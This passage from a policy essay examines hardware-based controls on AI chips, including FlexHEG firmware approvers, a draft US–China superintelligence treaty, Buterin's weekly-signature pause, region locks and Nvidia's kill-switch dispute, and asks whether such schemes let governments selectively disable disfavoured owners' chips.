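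Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous version of this, in which one approver might secretly discover how to bypass the hardware on its own chips and then refuse all further updates. Its rivals' chips would lock down while its own kept working.

The proposed remedy is that when the approvers cannot all agree on a new firmware version, a smaller group of them, or in the simplest case just one, could extend the life of the current version. That would prevent a lockdown but also make cheating easy. A state could join the others in signing a stricter rule, then secretly extend the old firmware for some of its own data centers. The chips there would have no way to detect the new rule.

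Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore requires a larger share of the approvers, such as a majority, to sign an extension. With three approvers, two must sign, but two can also block an extension. Aarne and Petrie concede that the pair could threaten to do so unless the third met their demands. They note that some people might welcome this leverage if a group of states used it to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

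A hostage threat of this kind would normally hurt the states making it, since their own chips run the same firmware. The pair could avoid this by signing an extension and withholding the file from the third state. Requiring states to publish every extension would help, because an update that isn't tied to a device ID works on any chip that gets a copy. To detect secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove to other states which firmware they are running, but a government could again claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each approver's private key inside a FlexHEG processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

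An opposition-linked firm would be no worse off than its competitors in such a standoff, because the firmware would expire for all of them. The powers approvers would have over each other would mainly affect whole countries.

Dividing the keys helps only if the chips enforce the division. If two blocs do not trust each other's engineers, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could build its own security processor and that every chip could contain both. The chip would lock down if their outputs did not match, so a hidden flaw in one processor could not by itself allow a forbidden computation. But the design would do little to prevent wrongful denial, because a flaw that made one processor reject a permitted computation would still stop the chip, just as one signatory can block a license that needs two signatures.

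States would also have to settle these matters early, since the approvers' keys go into the chips at assembly. Ansari warns that a few companies may dominate chip manufacturing for only about as long as the hardware takes to develop and spread. If rival powers spent those years arguing over who should be an approver, they might end up with chips that accepted approvals only from the manufacturer or its home government.

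### A draft treaty run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has published a draft treaty that shows what international control might look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

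The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week under favorable conditions. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens (fragments of text). The approval requirement would therefore affect fairly modest developers, perhaps including a university building a model for a minority language, but not a newspaper that only used an existing model.

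A run in the middle range may start only after inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, have approved it in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the article does not limit their grounds for refusal. With the invented 20% error rates used earlier, this two-holder system would wrongly deny 36% of legitimate applicants and wrongly approve 4% of dangerous ones. This fits the authors' priorities, because they think a single failure could lead to human extinction.

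How much this protects a developer from its own government depends on the country. A developer in Brazil would need American and Chinese approval, but the Brazilian government could not block the license by refusing to sign. If the developer were in China or the United States, its own government could still veto the license, and so could the other government.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The council could admit other states, but all its proactive decisions would need consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would handle chip tracking, inspections and controls on research, and any council member could veto the body's decisions. The body's director could change the training thresholds immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

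The draft lists remote deactivation among the possible ways to enforce compliance, though it doesn't require an operating license for every chip. The council could disable chips if nobody could verify how their owners were using them. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States and China would presumably both have to agree. One power could therefore easily block a training run, but would find it hard to disable a data center remotely on its own.

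The second protection might fail after a switch to expiring licenses, the only reliable way to disable chips remotely. The council would have to keep renewing the licenses, and if each renewal required consensus, either member could shut down a data center by withholding its consent. A treaty that adopted expiring licenses would need to make renewal the default and require agreement only for a refusal.

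### What the draft leaves to domestic authorities

Individual states would still do much of the practical work. Article V of the draft would require each state to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility within 120 days. The state would give the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

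Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find the smaller clusters. Governments could require owners to report their chips, search sales and financial records, interview data center technicians and send in the police if they suspected someone was hiding chips. International inspectors would oversee the process and could accompany officials moving chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

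The draft does not require governments to own the chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership and international monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The draft describes this as not too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way.

That may be true for an ordinary company, but a small publisher or regional university with 20 H100s would have to give up physical possession of them and depend for access on a data center operator under the host government's jurisdiction. The government would also have an up-to-date list of who owned which chips. This dependence and the list would both make selective denial easier, even if the government had no role in approving training runs.

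International inspectors might notice if a government moved a disfavored owner's chips and then cut off access. However, their task under Article V is to make sure no chips escape monitoring. The article does not require a government to keep a lawful cluster running, so a needless shutdown would not breach it.

### The authors' answer on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse centralized AI infrastructure, as well as the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They mainly reply that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that followed its instructions, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to prevent a permanent dictatorship. A halt would give governments and the public time to build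 institutions that could prevent this.

The argument is strong if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it. Someone who accepts both premises could reasonably tolerate some abuse of chip controls to avoid a permanent dictatorship. But the argument is a reason to prefer a halt to no halt, and gives little guidance on how to design one. A treaty could restrict training just as tightly while giving owners more protection against selective denial, for example by requiring both council members to agree before anyone could shut down a lawful data center.

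The paper also points out that some of the powers involved already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where a treaty would expand these powers, multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency could reduce the danger, according to the paper.

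Of these, narrow authority is the most developed in the draft, which does not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations and exempts much research on specific applications. Multilateral control would involve only two governments at the start, so it is weaker than it sounds. The two could also trade favors across other parts of the agreement. For example, one might withhold approval from a developer the other disliked in return for a concession on inspections.

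The draft's transparency provisions are mostly aimed at cheating. The draft protects whistleblowers who report concealed chips, forbidden training or false declarations, and even offers them asylum. It would not clearly protect an official who revealed that a government had cut off a lawful data center for political reasons, because the shutdown might not violate the agreement. A treaty could fix this by making selective denial a violation, which would also give inspectors a reason to ask why a lawful data center had been shut down.

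## The case for rules that cannot single out a chip owner

A treaty banning selective denial of licenses would work only if inspectors noticed violations and governments objected to them. Some designers would rather make selective denial technically impossible. They consider device-specific licenses dangerous whether a ministry, a foreign power or an international agency issues them. If the same rules applied to all covered chips, or if all the chips ran and stopped together, nobody could switch off an opposition newspaper's servers without also switching off everyone else's.

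### One ruleset on every chip

David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally wanted chips to enforce an internationally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a chip in his original scheme would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know its owner or location. A government without that information would struggle to aim a restriction at a particular owner.

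A limit on training runs, for example, could be enforced without singling out any chip owner. The security processor beside each chip counts the operations that go into an intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt to it. When chips combine their results, the processors add up the receipts without counting any work twice. If the next step would push the total over the limit, the processors block it. A company with opposition ties faces the same limit as a state-owned one, and neither has to apply for a license.

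The people who approve firmware updates could still change the rules. But a government that wanted to hurt one company would need a general rule that hurt that company and spared the firms the government favors, and it would have to get the other approvers to sign it.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

It may not be hard to write a rule that targets a group without naming it. The earlier tactic of slowing down a type of chip that a rival state mainly uses would also work inside a country. Suppose universities in a minority region bought most of their chips from one supplier and the rest of the country bought from another. A rule that slowed the first supplier's chips would mainly affect those universities without mentioning them or their region. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that could ensure neutral rules.

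Rules about training data could have a similar effect. FlexHEG chips might be able to confirm that a model was trained only on audited datasets, and a ruleset could require this. If nobody had audited a large collection of text in a minority language, its speakers could not train a model on that text, while the rule would hardly affect developers working in the majority language.

A ruleset could also forbid chips from running powerful models without certain safeguards. A safeguard that blocks instructions for making weapons would affect few legitimate users. One that blocks material the government defines as "extremist" could stop journalists from analyzing an opposition movement's documents, even if it applied to every chip in the country.

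The most direct way to single out an owner would be to write a list of device IDs into the ruleset and have every chip stop if its own ID is listed. All chips would run identical code, but only the listed ones would shut down. FlexHEG's designers want the firmware to be open source, so outsiders could see the list and the approvers would have to defend it. A truly uniform ruleset would have to exclude device IDs and anything else that identifies particular chips or their owners.

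Under European law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A court can judge this by comparing the rule's effects on different groups and asking why the government needs it, but a chip cannot make that comparison. Uniform rules therefore best protect owners who use the same chips and models as everyone else. It would be hard to target an ordinary news site with a uniform rule, but easier to target a community with its own language and its own model.

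### Buterin's weekly signatures

A simpler scheme would avoid judging workloads at all. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes one in his essay *d/acc* (2025). He would prefer to start with liability, so that people could sue those responsible for harm from AI. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. His word for this is to "soft-pause". The terms are:

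- The scheme covers newly produced industrial-scale AI hardware but exempts consumer devices.
- A trusted chip inside the hardware lets it keep running only if it receives signatures from three out of three "major international bodies" once a week. Buterin does not name the bodies, but at least one must have no military affiliation.
- The signatures are device-independent, so the same set works on all covered hardware.
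- As an option, the hardware could also demand a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof confirms a fact without revealing anything else, and a blockchain is a public record that is very hard to alter.

Without the optional proof that signatures were published, the three bodies might secretly sign for a favored army or company during a pause and send it the signatures. If the hardware accepted only published signatures, the favored user could not run its chips without giving everyone else the means to run theirs.

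Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules. They could do so under a legal order to shut down, but a signature shared by all chips would make such exemptions technically difficult. He also criticizes export controls for trusting only one side, and would rather limit everyone equally.

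Licenses that cover all industrial AI hardware at once protect against selective denial much better than device-specific licenses do. A government that wanted to silence a newspaper could no longer ask for a refusal aimed at the newspaper's cloud company. It would have to persuade one of the three bodies to stop industrial AI hardware worldwide, including the government's own.

The government might instead try to keep the signatures from reaching the company. Buterin expects owners to download them every week, but all owners can use the same copy, and three signatures of a common 64-byte type would fit into two text messages. The optional proof would make the file somewhat larger, but someone could still carry it into a blockaded town on a memory stick.

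The drawback is that nobody can stop one violator without stopping everyone who uses the same kind of hardware. If a company started a forbidden training run, the three bodies could either let it continue or shut down every hospital, university and business that relied on that hardware. Most violations would not justify such a broad shutdown, and violators would know it. Governments would have to fall back on police, courts and sanctions.

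The scheme would not solve the missing-chips problem either, because missing chips would keep running on the same public file as the rest. If 1% of a country's chips were missing, stopping them would also idle the other 99% and all covered hardware abroad. Rivals that wanted to rule out secret projects would need some other way to find the missing chips.

Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could also stop the world's chips, by accident or to extract a concession. The bodies would have to provide three signatures a week, or 156 a year. If each signature had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of not arriving on time, because of a cyberattack or a funding dispute, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year would be about 14%. The bodies could guard against this by signing several weeks ahead, but then a deliberate pause would also take several weeks to begin.

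Equal treatment might not survive a long pause. If 1–10% of the world's computing power remained, mostly in older or consumer hardware, competition for it would be fierce. A government could take over what was left on its territory and allocate it to its friends, even if the signatures still applied equally to every covered chip.

Buterin presents the scheme as a stopgap with "holes". He argues that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. This is a reason not to use the pause as a permanent control, and it also makes the pause a poor replacement for licenses that must enforce a treaty over decades.

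### Computation that stays available

An all-or-nothing pause stops harmless work along with dangerous work. Baseline rulesets, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares to a "bill of rights", would exempt some of the harmless work in advance. A hostile authority could still refuse a license, but the owner could continue the exempt work.

One permitted use would be any computation on a small enough cluster. The chips would have to confirm how many of them were connected and that their link outside the cluster was too slow for it to form part of a larger one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a technique for this called "encrypted cluster formation". The designers would set the maximum size at roughly what criminals could get anyway, since restricting smaller clusters would achieve little.

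The baseline could also permit particular workloads on clusters of any size. An authority would sign each workload it judged safe, such as answering questions with a specific model and specific safeguards, and could never withdraw that approval. If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that serve AI models to users could run without an operating license. Owners would need one only to develop new models or do other unapproved work.

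That would protect a newspaper that used a popular model, but much depends on who grants the approvals. If one government could approve workloads alone, it could approve its own forbidden projects. If approval required broad agreement, a model for a small language might wait for years, because few governments would care enough to examine it. Since approvals are irrevocable, a model that turned out dangerous would stay approved on every chip with that baseline.

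Aarne and Petrie suggest that a generous baseline could also make states more willing to accept majority voting on rules. A state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to the baseline and continue most ordinary uses. But it would have to give up research on the most advanced AI, and they doubt a major state would accept that indefinitely.

### Whom a 16-chip exemption would protect

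Neither of these FlexHEG papers proposes a maximum size for exempt clusters. The draft superintelligence treaty requires monitoring only for concentrations of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold to catch secret AI projects, and their draft does not propose a baseline ruleset, but a treaty could use the same number and let any cluster of up to 16 H100s run without a license.

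The table gives rough times for several kinds of work on such a cluster, assuming the chips run at 40% of their full rate in training and 10% when answering users, which is usually less efficient. The first two rows are for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Work | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One day's use by a newsroom of 500 people, at a million tokens each | 7 × 10^19 | 12 hours |
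| Adapting an existing model to 100 million tokens of new text | 4 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
| Training up to the draft treaty's lower threshold | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 20 years |

A newsroom that owned its chips would be well protected. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so the first row allows plenty even for journalists searching leaked documents. A smaller paper could run the same model on two H100s, which cost about $62,000 without the rest of the server.

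Newsrooms that rent computing power would still depend on their cloud company's license if the company ran thousands of chips as one large system. An independent publisher that expected trouble would have to buy its own machines or find a cloud company that kept its customers on separate small clusters.

How much the exemption protected a startup would depend on its business. Adapting an existing model for local doctors or lawyers would be easy with 16 H100s. Serving it to the public would be harder, because the cluster could process only about a billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 10,000 customers using 100,000 tokens each. The exemption would give almost no help to a startup that wanted to build its own large model, judging by the 20 years in the last row. An authority could therefore leave an opposition-linked company free to use AI but keep it from competing with the leading developers.

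The effect on a regional data center with 1,000 H100s would depend on how the treaty defined a cluster. If the limit applied to chips on the same fast network, the operator could divide the chips into 62 clusters of 16, joined by slow links. The region would keep nearly all its computing power for everyday services and lose only the ability to run large jobs. If the limit applied to all the chips in a building, the data center could keep only 16 running, or 1.6% of them. The draft treaty is closer to the second definition, because it restricts concentrations of chips outside monitored facilities.

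The more generous definition protects more people but poses a bigger risk to the treaty. Engineers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, and the 62 clusters together would have enough computing power to train a model well above the draft's upper threshold. The risk would therefore depend largely on whether chips could reliably measure and limit traffic between clusters.

### Anonymous location checks and region locks

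Location checks can also treat chips alike. Normally the owner of a landmark server knows which chip it is checking. In an anonymous version, the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself and times the reply. It can then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing exactly where.

If chips had to pass such a check to run, the check would act as a region lock. A landmark that can't tell chips apart can't ignore only one owner's messages. According to Aarne and Petrie, whoever owned the landmarks would have some discretion over where people could use chips, but could not discriminate among devices.

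*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the authority could get around this by answering only chips that give up their anonymity. Internet addresses might also reveal an owner. A host government could ask telecom companies which data center was using an address and then block its messages. Owners usually hide their addresses by sending traffic through another computer, but the added delay would make the chip appear farther away, perhaps too far to pass the check.

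Even if chip owners stayed anonymous, a government could use a region lock to shut down chips across a whole area. If it distrusted a minority region, it could turn off the landmark there, and every chip that depended on it would stop. The government would not need a list of owners or a reason to refuse any of them, and it could blame a technical fault.

How precisely a government could target a region's chips by turning off landmarks would depend on where the landmarks were and how quickly chips had to receive a reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a chip must be within about 100 kilometers of a landmark to receive a reply within one millisecond. Suppose a minority region is 200 kilometers across and has one landmark in the middle, and the next landmark is 500 kilometers away in the capital. With a one-millisecond limit, turning off the regional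 landmark would stop the region's chips and leave the capital's running.

With a limit of ten milliseconds, the landmark in the capital could confirm the location of chips up to 1,000 kilometers away, including the region's, so turning off the local landmark would have no effect. But a circle that large might also contain parts of several other countries, which would make the lock much less useful against smuggling. A shorter limit would help a treaty keep chips in the right place, but it would also let a government disable the chips in a single region by turning off the landmark there.

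Very close landmarks would bring back the power to single out an owner. If a landmark stood beside a data center and the time limit was short enough to exclude all other sites, turning off the landmark would amount to refusing that data center a license. A treaty could prevent this by fixing a minimum time limit and requiring several landmarks with different owners to cover every area. A host government could still unplug any foreign landmarks on its territory.

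Stopping all the chips in a region would also hurt hospitals, banks and companies loyal to the government, which might deter the government from doing it. The deterrent would be weakest in a poor region, or one where the government regarded most people as hostile. Officials could also protect their own work by moving it elsewhere, or by running a private landmark that only government networks could reach.

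Unlike offline licenses and shared signatures, region locks also require the chip to exchange messages with a landmark in real time, so nobody can bring it permission on a memory stick. If an internet shutdown lasted beyond the next location check, AI chips in the region would stop working, even on local data.

### Rules about future rules

All of these protections depend on firmware that someone can update. The approvers might agree on a neutral ruleset and later add device IDs, remove the baseline or require chips to report their owners. Dalrymple's original design would have prevented this by restricting future rulesets. A chip would reject a forbidden change even if every approver had signed it.

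This would require a permanent bottom layer of firmware that examined each new ruleset, and any mistake in that layer would also be permanent. The designers would need a formal language for writing rules, with precise definitions of ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". The language would have to be flexible enough for future technology but simple enough for people to predict what each rule would do. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can yet write a precise rule against favoring or harming particular states, and a rule to protect a newspaper or a minority region seems no easier.

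They consider it more feasible to build a "ratchet," which lets rules change only by becoming more permissive. A simple way to do this is to let owners decide whether to install updates, since they will tend to reject any that take away something they want. A government could not then use an update to impose a new restriction on its opponents.

But a ratchet also prevents new restrictions that turn out to be necessary, and owners could refuse to repair security flaws. To work against dangerous AI, a ratchet would probably have to start with very strict rules, such as a ban on all workloads above a moderate size. The approvers would then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Those exceptions could also be selective, if the approvers took the government's preferred uses first and kept a minority-language model waiting.

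Dalrymple and his co-authors came to doubt the original, fully automatic design for FlexHEG while writing *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but think key parts of that design are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and researchers cannot yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. States might also reject binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

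Doubts about physical security matter most for selective denial. No new device's tamper-proofing could be trusted completely, so inspectors would have to visit some of the chips. To do that, they would need a register of owners and locations, which the uniform design was supposed to make unnecessary. A government that had the register and could also influence firmware updates would have much of what it needed to target an owner.

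Aarne and Petrie also describe baseline rulesets as technically very challenging and expect they might have to come later. Nobody could reliably force owners to update a baseline, so any flaw in it would be very hard to remove. If someone found a way to make a large cluster look like many small ones, owners could keep using it on every chip that contained the flaw. Early chips might therefore have a license requirement but no baseline to soften it.

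Even if engineers solved these problems, the people in charge of the rules might not agree to limit their own power. Dalrymple and his co-authors conclude that the best way to achieve the spirit of the original design is probably to use FlexHEG only for verification, perhaps with voluntary, temporary commitments by owners, and to leave out any mechanism for forcing updates.

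## The case against any power to disable chips remotely

Dalrymple and his co-authors turned to verification partly because they doubted that engineers could build fair, automatic enforcement. Other critics would reject remote disablement even if it worked as designed. If nobody can disable a chip remotely, then a hostile ministry, a foreign rival, a hacker or a corrupt international official can't either.

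*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., February 2024) discusses remote enforcement as a distant option for extreme dangers. It has since become a political issue. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about a possible off-switch in its chips, and Nvidia responded by attacking the whole idea of such a switch. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said in November 2026 that he would propose a bill the following year to require licenses for operating advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

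Critics predict that someone will steal or misuse the keys, that buyers will abandon suppliers they distrust, and that officials will use the power for purposes it wasn't built for. Each prediction needs its own evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Nvidia, China and the H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export restrictions. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). It claimed that unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's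 tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature (China Daily, 2025).

The tracking claim had some basis. Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. The claim about remote shutdown was weaker. Petrie had argued that existing chips probably had the security features needed for a license check, but a chip with those features does not necessarily have a working off-switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

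A few days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He thinks good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut down a system.

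Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in China. It expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there, and had recently said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt in sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia published the statement in Chinese as well as English. Its financial interest doesn't make Reber's argument wrong, but it does mean his word is not independent evidence.

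Much of the statement is about hidden switches that work without the user's consent. Treaty licenses, by contrast, would be public, and chip owners would know the expiry dates. Reber also lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use Nvidia's chips, but a treaty on data centers could exempt most such products. His warning about a single point of failure applies to public licenses too, because every covered chip would depend on the authority that signs its license.

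Civil-liberties organizations would be less self-interested critics than a chip company or the Chinese government. Several campaigned against mandated government access to encryption in the 1990s, but none seems to have taken a prominent position on operating licenses for AI chips.

### Stolen or misused keys

The policy scholar Dean Ball made a similar security argument a few months before Nvidia. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considers hardware that would check a chip's computations for signs that someone was misusing an AI model. He grants that it could relieve developers of detecting misuse themselves, which those who release their models for anyone to download can't do anyway. But he calls it at the very least "a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI computing hardware", and says that at worst it would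 let the government watch everything the chips did.

Ball's evidence is the Chinese infiltration of American telecommunications networks that came to light in 2024. US law requires phone companies to give police a way to carry out wiretaps, and he says the hackers got in at least partly through this mandated access. The precedent is troubling because a democratic government required the access for a lawful purpose and a foreign power still exploited it.

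But Ball objects to monitoring workloads, and an operating license need not reveal anything about them. Petrie's version also works on chips with no outside connection, so a hacker would have to attack the licensing authority or trick the owner into loading a bad file.

Stealing the authority's private key would mainly help someone keep chips running. The thief could license smuggled chips or a forbidden project, which would damage the treaty but not harm a newspaper. But the thief might also be able to disable chips, because Petrie's chips reject any license numbered lower than one they have already used. The thief could sign a license with the highest possible number and trick an owner into loading it. The chip might then reject every genuine license.

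An attacker could stop many chips by destroying the key that signs their licenses or disabling the office that uses it. With 18-day licenses, a million chips would need about 20 million signatures a year, or 55,000 a day. The authority would have to keep the key in regular use, so attackers and corrupt employees would have more opportunities to steal or misuse it than if it stayed in a vault. Requiring several signatures would make theft harder but add points of failure.

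Altered firmware could do more damage than a false license, because it might stop a chip immediately. But manufacturers already sign firmware, so refusing to build a licensing system would not remove that danger.

Reber relies on the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with a system that gave the government access to the keys. He points out that researchers found fundamental flaws in it. The best known, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze discovered in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Clipper shows that a mandated mechanism can be badly designed, but it isn't an example of thieves stealing the government's keys.

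### Buyers who distrust their suppliers

China's response to the H20 is some evidence that buyers will leave. Around the time of the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They did so because they suspected the chip had an off-switch, and a law openly requiring one would presumably alarm them more.

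China also had an economic reason to discourage purchases. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* notes that the ban protected Huawei and other Chinese companies from competition with the H20. By December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, as Eastland reported. US export limits, Chinese industrial policy and distrust could all have reduced sales, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

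American trade groups argue that mandatory tracking alone would reduce US companies' market share and benefit Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The groups' members have an obvious interest in avoiding the requirement. Ball argues more broadly that US export controls appear to have pushed China to invest more in its own chips, and that extra controls on the hardware would strengthen this incentive. Once China had a competitive chip industry, the controls would give Washington little leverage.

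Even if a system were designed honestly, suspicion of it would be hard to dispel. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think subtle flaws would be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defenses, because engineers understand those less well than cryptography. Some states might therefore accept only hardware they had helped design from scratch.

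Yet many buyers will accept a lot of uncertainty to get the best chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. People who buy from smugglers do so with little assurance about what is in the hardware.

Being able to switch suppliers would help a company whose government refused it licenses, provided it could import the chips, but it would also help anyone who wanted to evade the treaty. A treaty that covered every major manufacturer would be harder to evade, but it would leave a disfavored owner with no major supplier outside the treaty.

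### Powers that acquire new uses

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is a recent example of a technology acquiring a new use. The company presented it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would be used against smuggling, according to Infobae. Within a year, Nvidia announced a requirement for foreign neoclouds under which the tool will verify chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported.

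Reber had defended optional, user-controlled software as fundamentally different from a hardware kill switch, but Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for everyone. Nvidia announced the change under political pressure, before Congress had passed any law requiring it.

US export controls also grew. According to Ball, the Biden administration restricted a narrow range of products in 2022. Smugglers and companies found ways around the rules, and within about two years the administration was trying to regulate large data centers and the spread of advanced models around the world. The Trump administration later cut the controls back by abandoning that global plan. The controls were always aimed mainly at China, so their expansion served their original purpose.

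With his licensing plan, Foster seems to be returning to what he originally wanted rather than proposing another expansion. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act he co-sponsors is narrower and would only locate chips.

Ball also warns that a central AI regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" for industries that AI threatens, including education, health care, law and the media. They could lobby for rules that made AI less useful or slowed its spread. A licensing authority would be an attractive target for the same lobbying. It could favor established companies by delaying their competitors' licenses, even in a democracy where nobody was trying to silence the opposition.

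These examples make it more plausible that a government would misuse such a power to disable a domestic opponent's chips, but in none of them did a government do so. More direct evidence has to come from other technologies that governments have licensed or controlled.

### Verification without an off-switch

A verification-only system is meant to enforce a treaty without giving anyone the power to stop a chip. Suppose the treaty caps training runs at 10^25 operations. A security processor counts the operations and signs the total, which the owner sends to an international inspectorate. The inspectors check the signature and compare the chips that have reported with a register. If a run exceeds the limit or some chips fail to report, they ask for an explanation and may visit the data center. Other states could respond to a violation with sanctions or by refusing to sell the country more chips,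 but the chips it already has would keep working throughout.

Researchers have already demonstrated location verification on H100s, using the chips' ability to prove their identity. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that adding location would require little technical change because chips already send out data on temperature and power use. Reliable reports on training are further off because they need secure on-chip metering.

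Inspectors could rely on these reports only if nobody had tampered with the hardware. Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin monitoring at the factory, with cameras and a representative of each major bloc on site. Manufacturers would send the security processors to randomly chosen testing centers run by someone else. Inspectors would also extensively test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000.

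If someone slipped n altered devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n. That is 63% for 1,000 devices and more than 99.99% for 10,000, but only about 1% for ten. Training a powerful model in secret would take many compromised chips, but a few might be enough to run or adapt an existing model in a forbidden way, and Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore work much better against large training projects, and the other safeguards would have to catch smaller violations. Licensing has the same weakness, since an owner who has broken a chip's security could also bypass the license check.

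Even verification-only hardware would have to react to tampering. Aarne and Petrie's tests would check that a device disables itself when someone interferes with it. A less drastic design could erase the chip's signing key instead, so the chip would keep computing but could no longer produce valid reports. Only physical tampering should trigger either reaction. If a message from outside could also trigger it, it could become an off-switch.

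### Whether verification gives governments new power

The FlexHEG paper claims that verification-only hardware would give governments no new coercive power. This is true in the narrow sense that a government could not use the chip to stop its owner's work and would have to rely on its existing powers.

But a government could make verification compulsory and punish firms that refused. Suppose it required data centers to prove that they ran only approved models. A news organization might refuse because the proof would expose how it analyzed leaked documents. The government could then prosecute it for failing to verify, without having to show that it had done anything dangerous. If the organization complied, officials would gain reliable information that they might not have been able to get before. Verification would strengthen the government's existing powers, even without adding an off-switch.

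A government could also connect verification to a switch outside the chip, for example by forbidding electricity companies to supply any large data center without a current certificate of compliance. Delaying a certificate would then have much the same effect as refusing a license. Owners would be somewhat better protected, because the electricity company would have to take part and could object, and data centers with their own generators could keep running.

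The treaty could reduce this danger by limiting what the chips could prove. They might confirm that a training run stayed below the cap but reveal nothing about its data or purpose. They could also encrypt their reports so that only the international inspectorate could read them. These limits would need to be hard to change. If the security processor sat between the AI chip and its network connection, a firmware update might let it block traffic as well as measure it. A more trustworthy design would physically prevent the processor from interfering with the AI chip.

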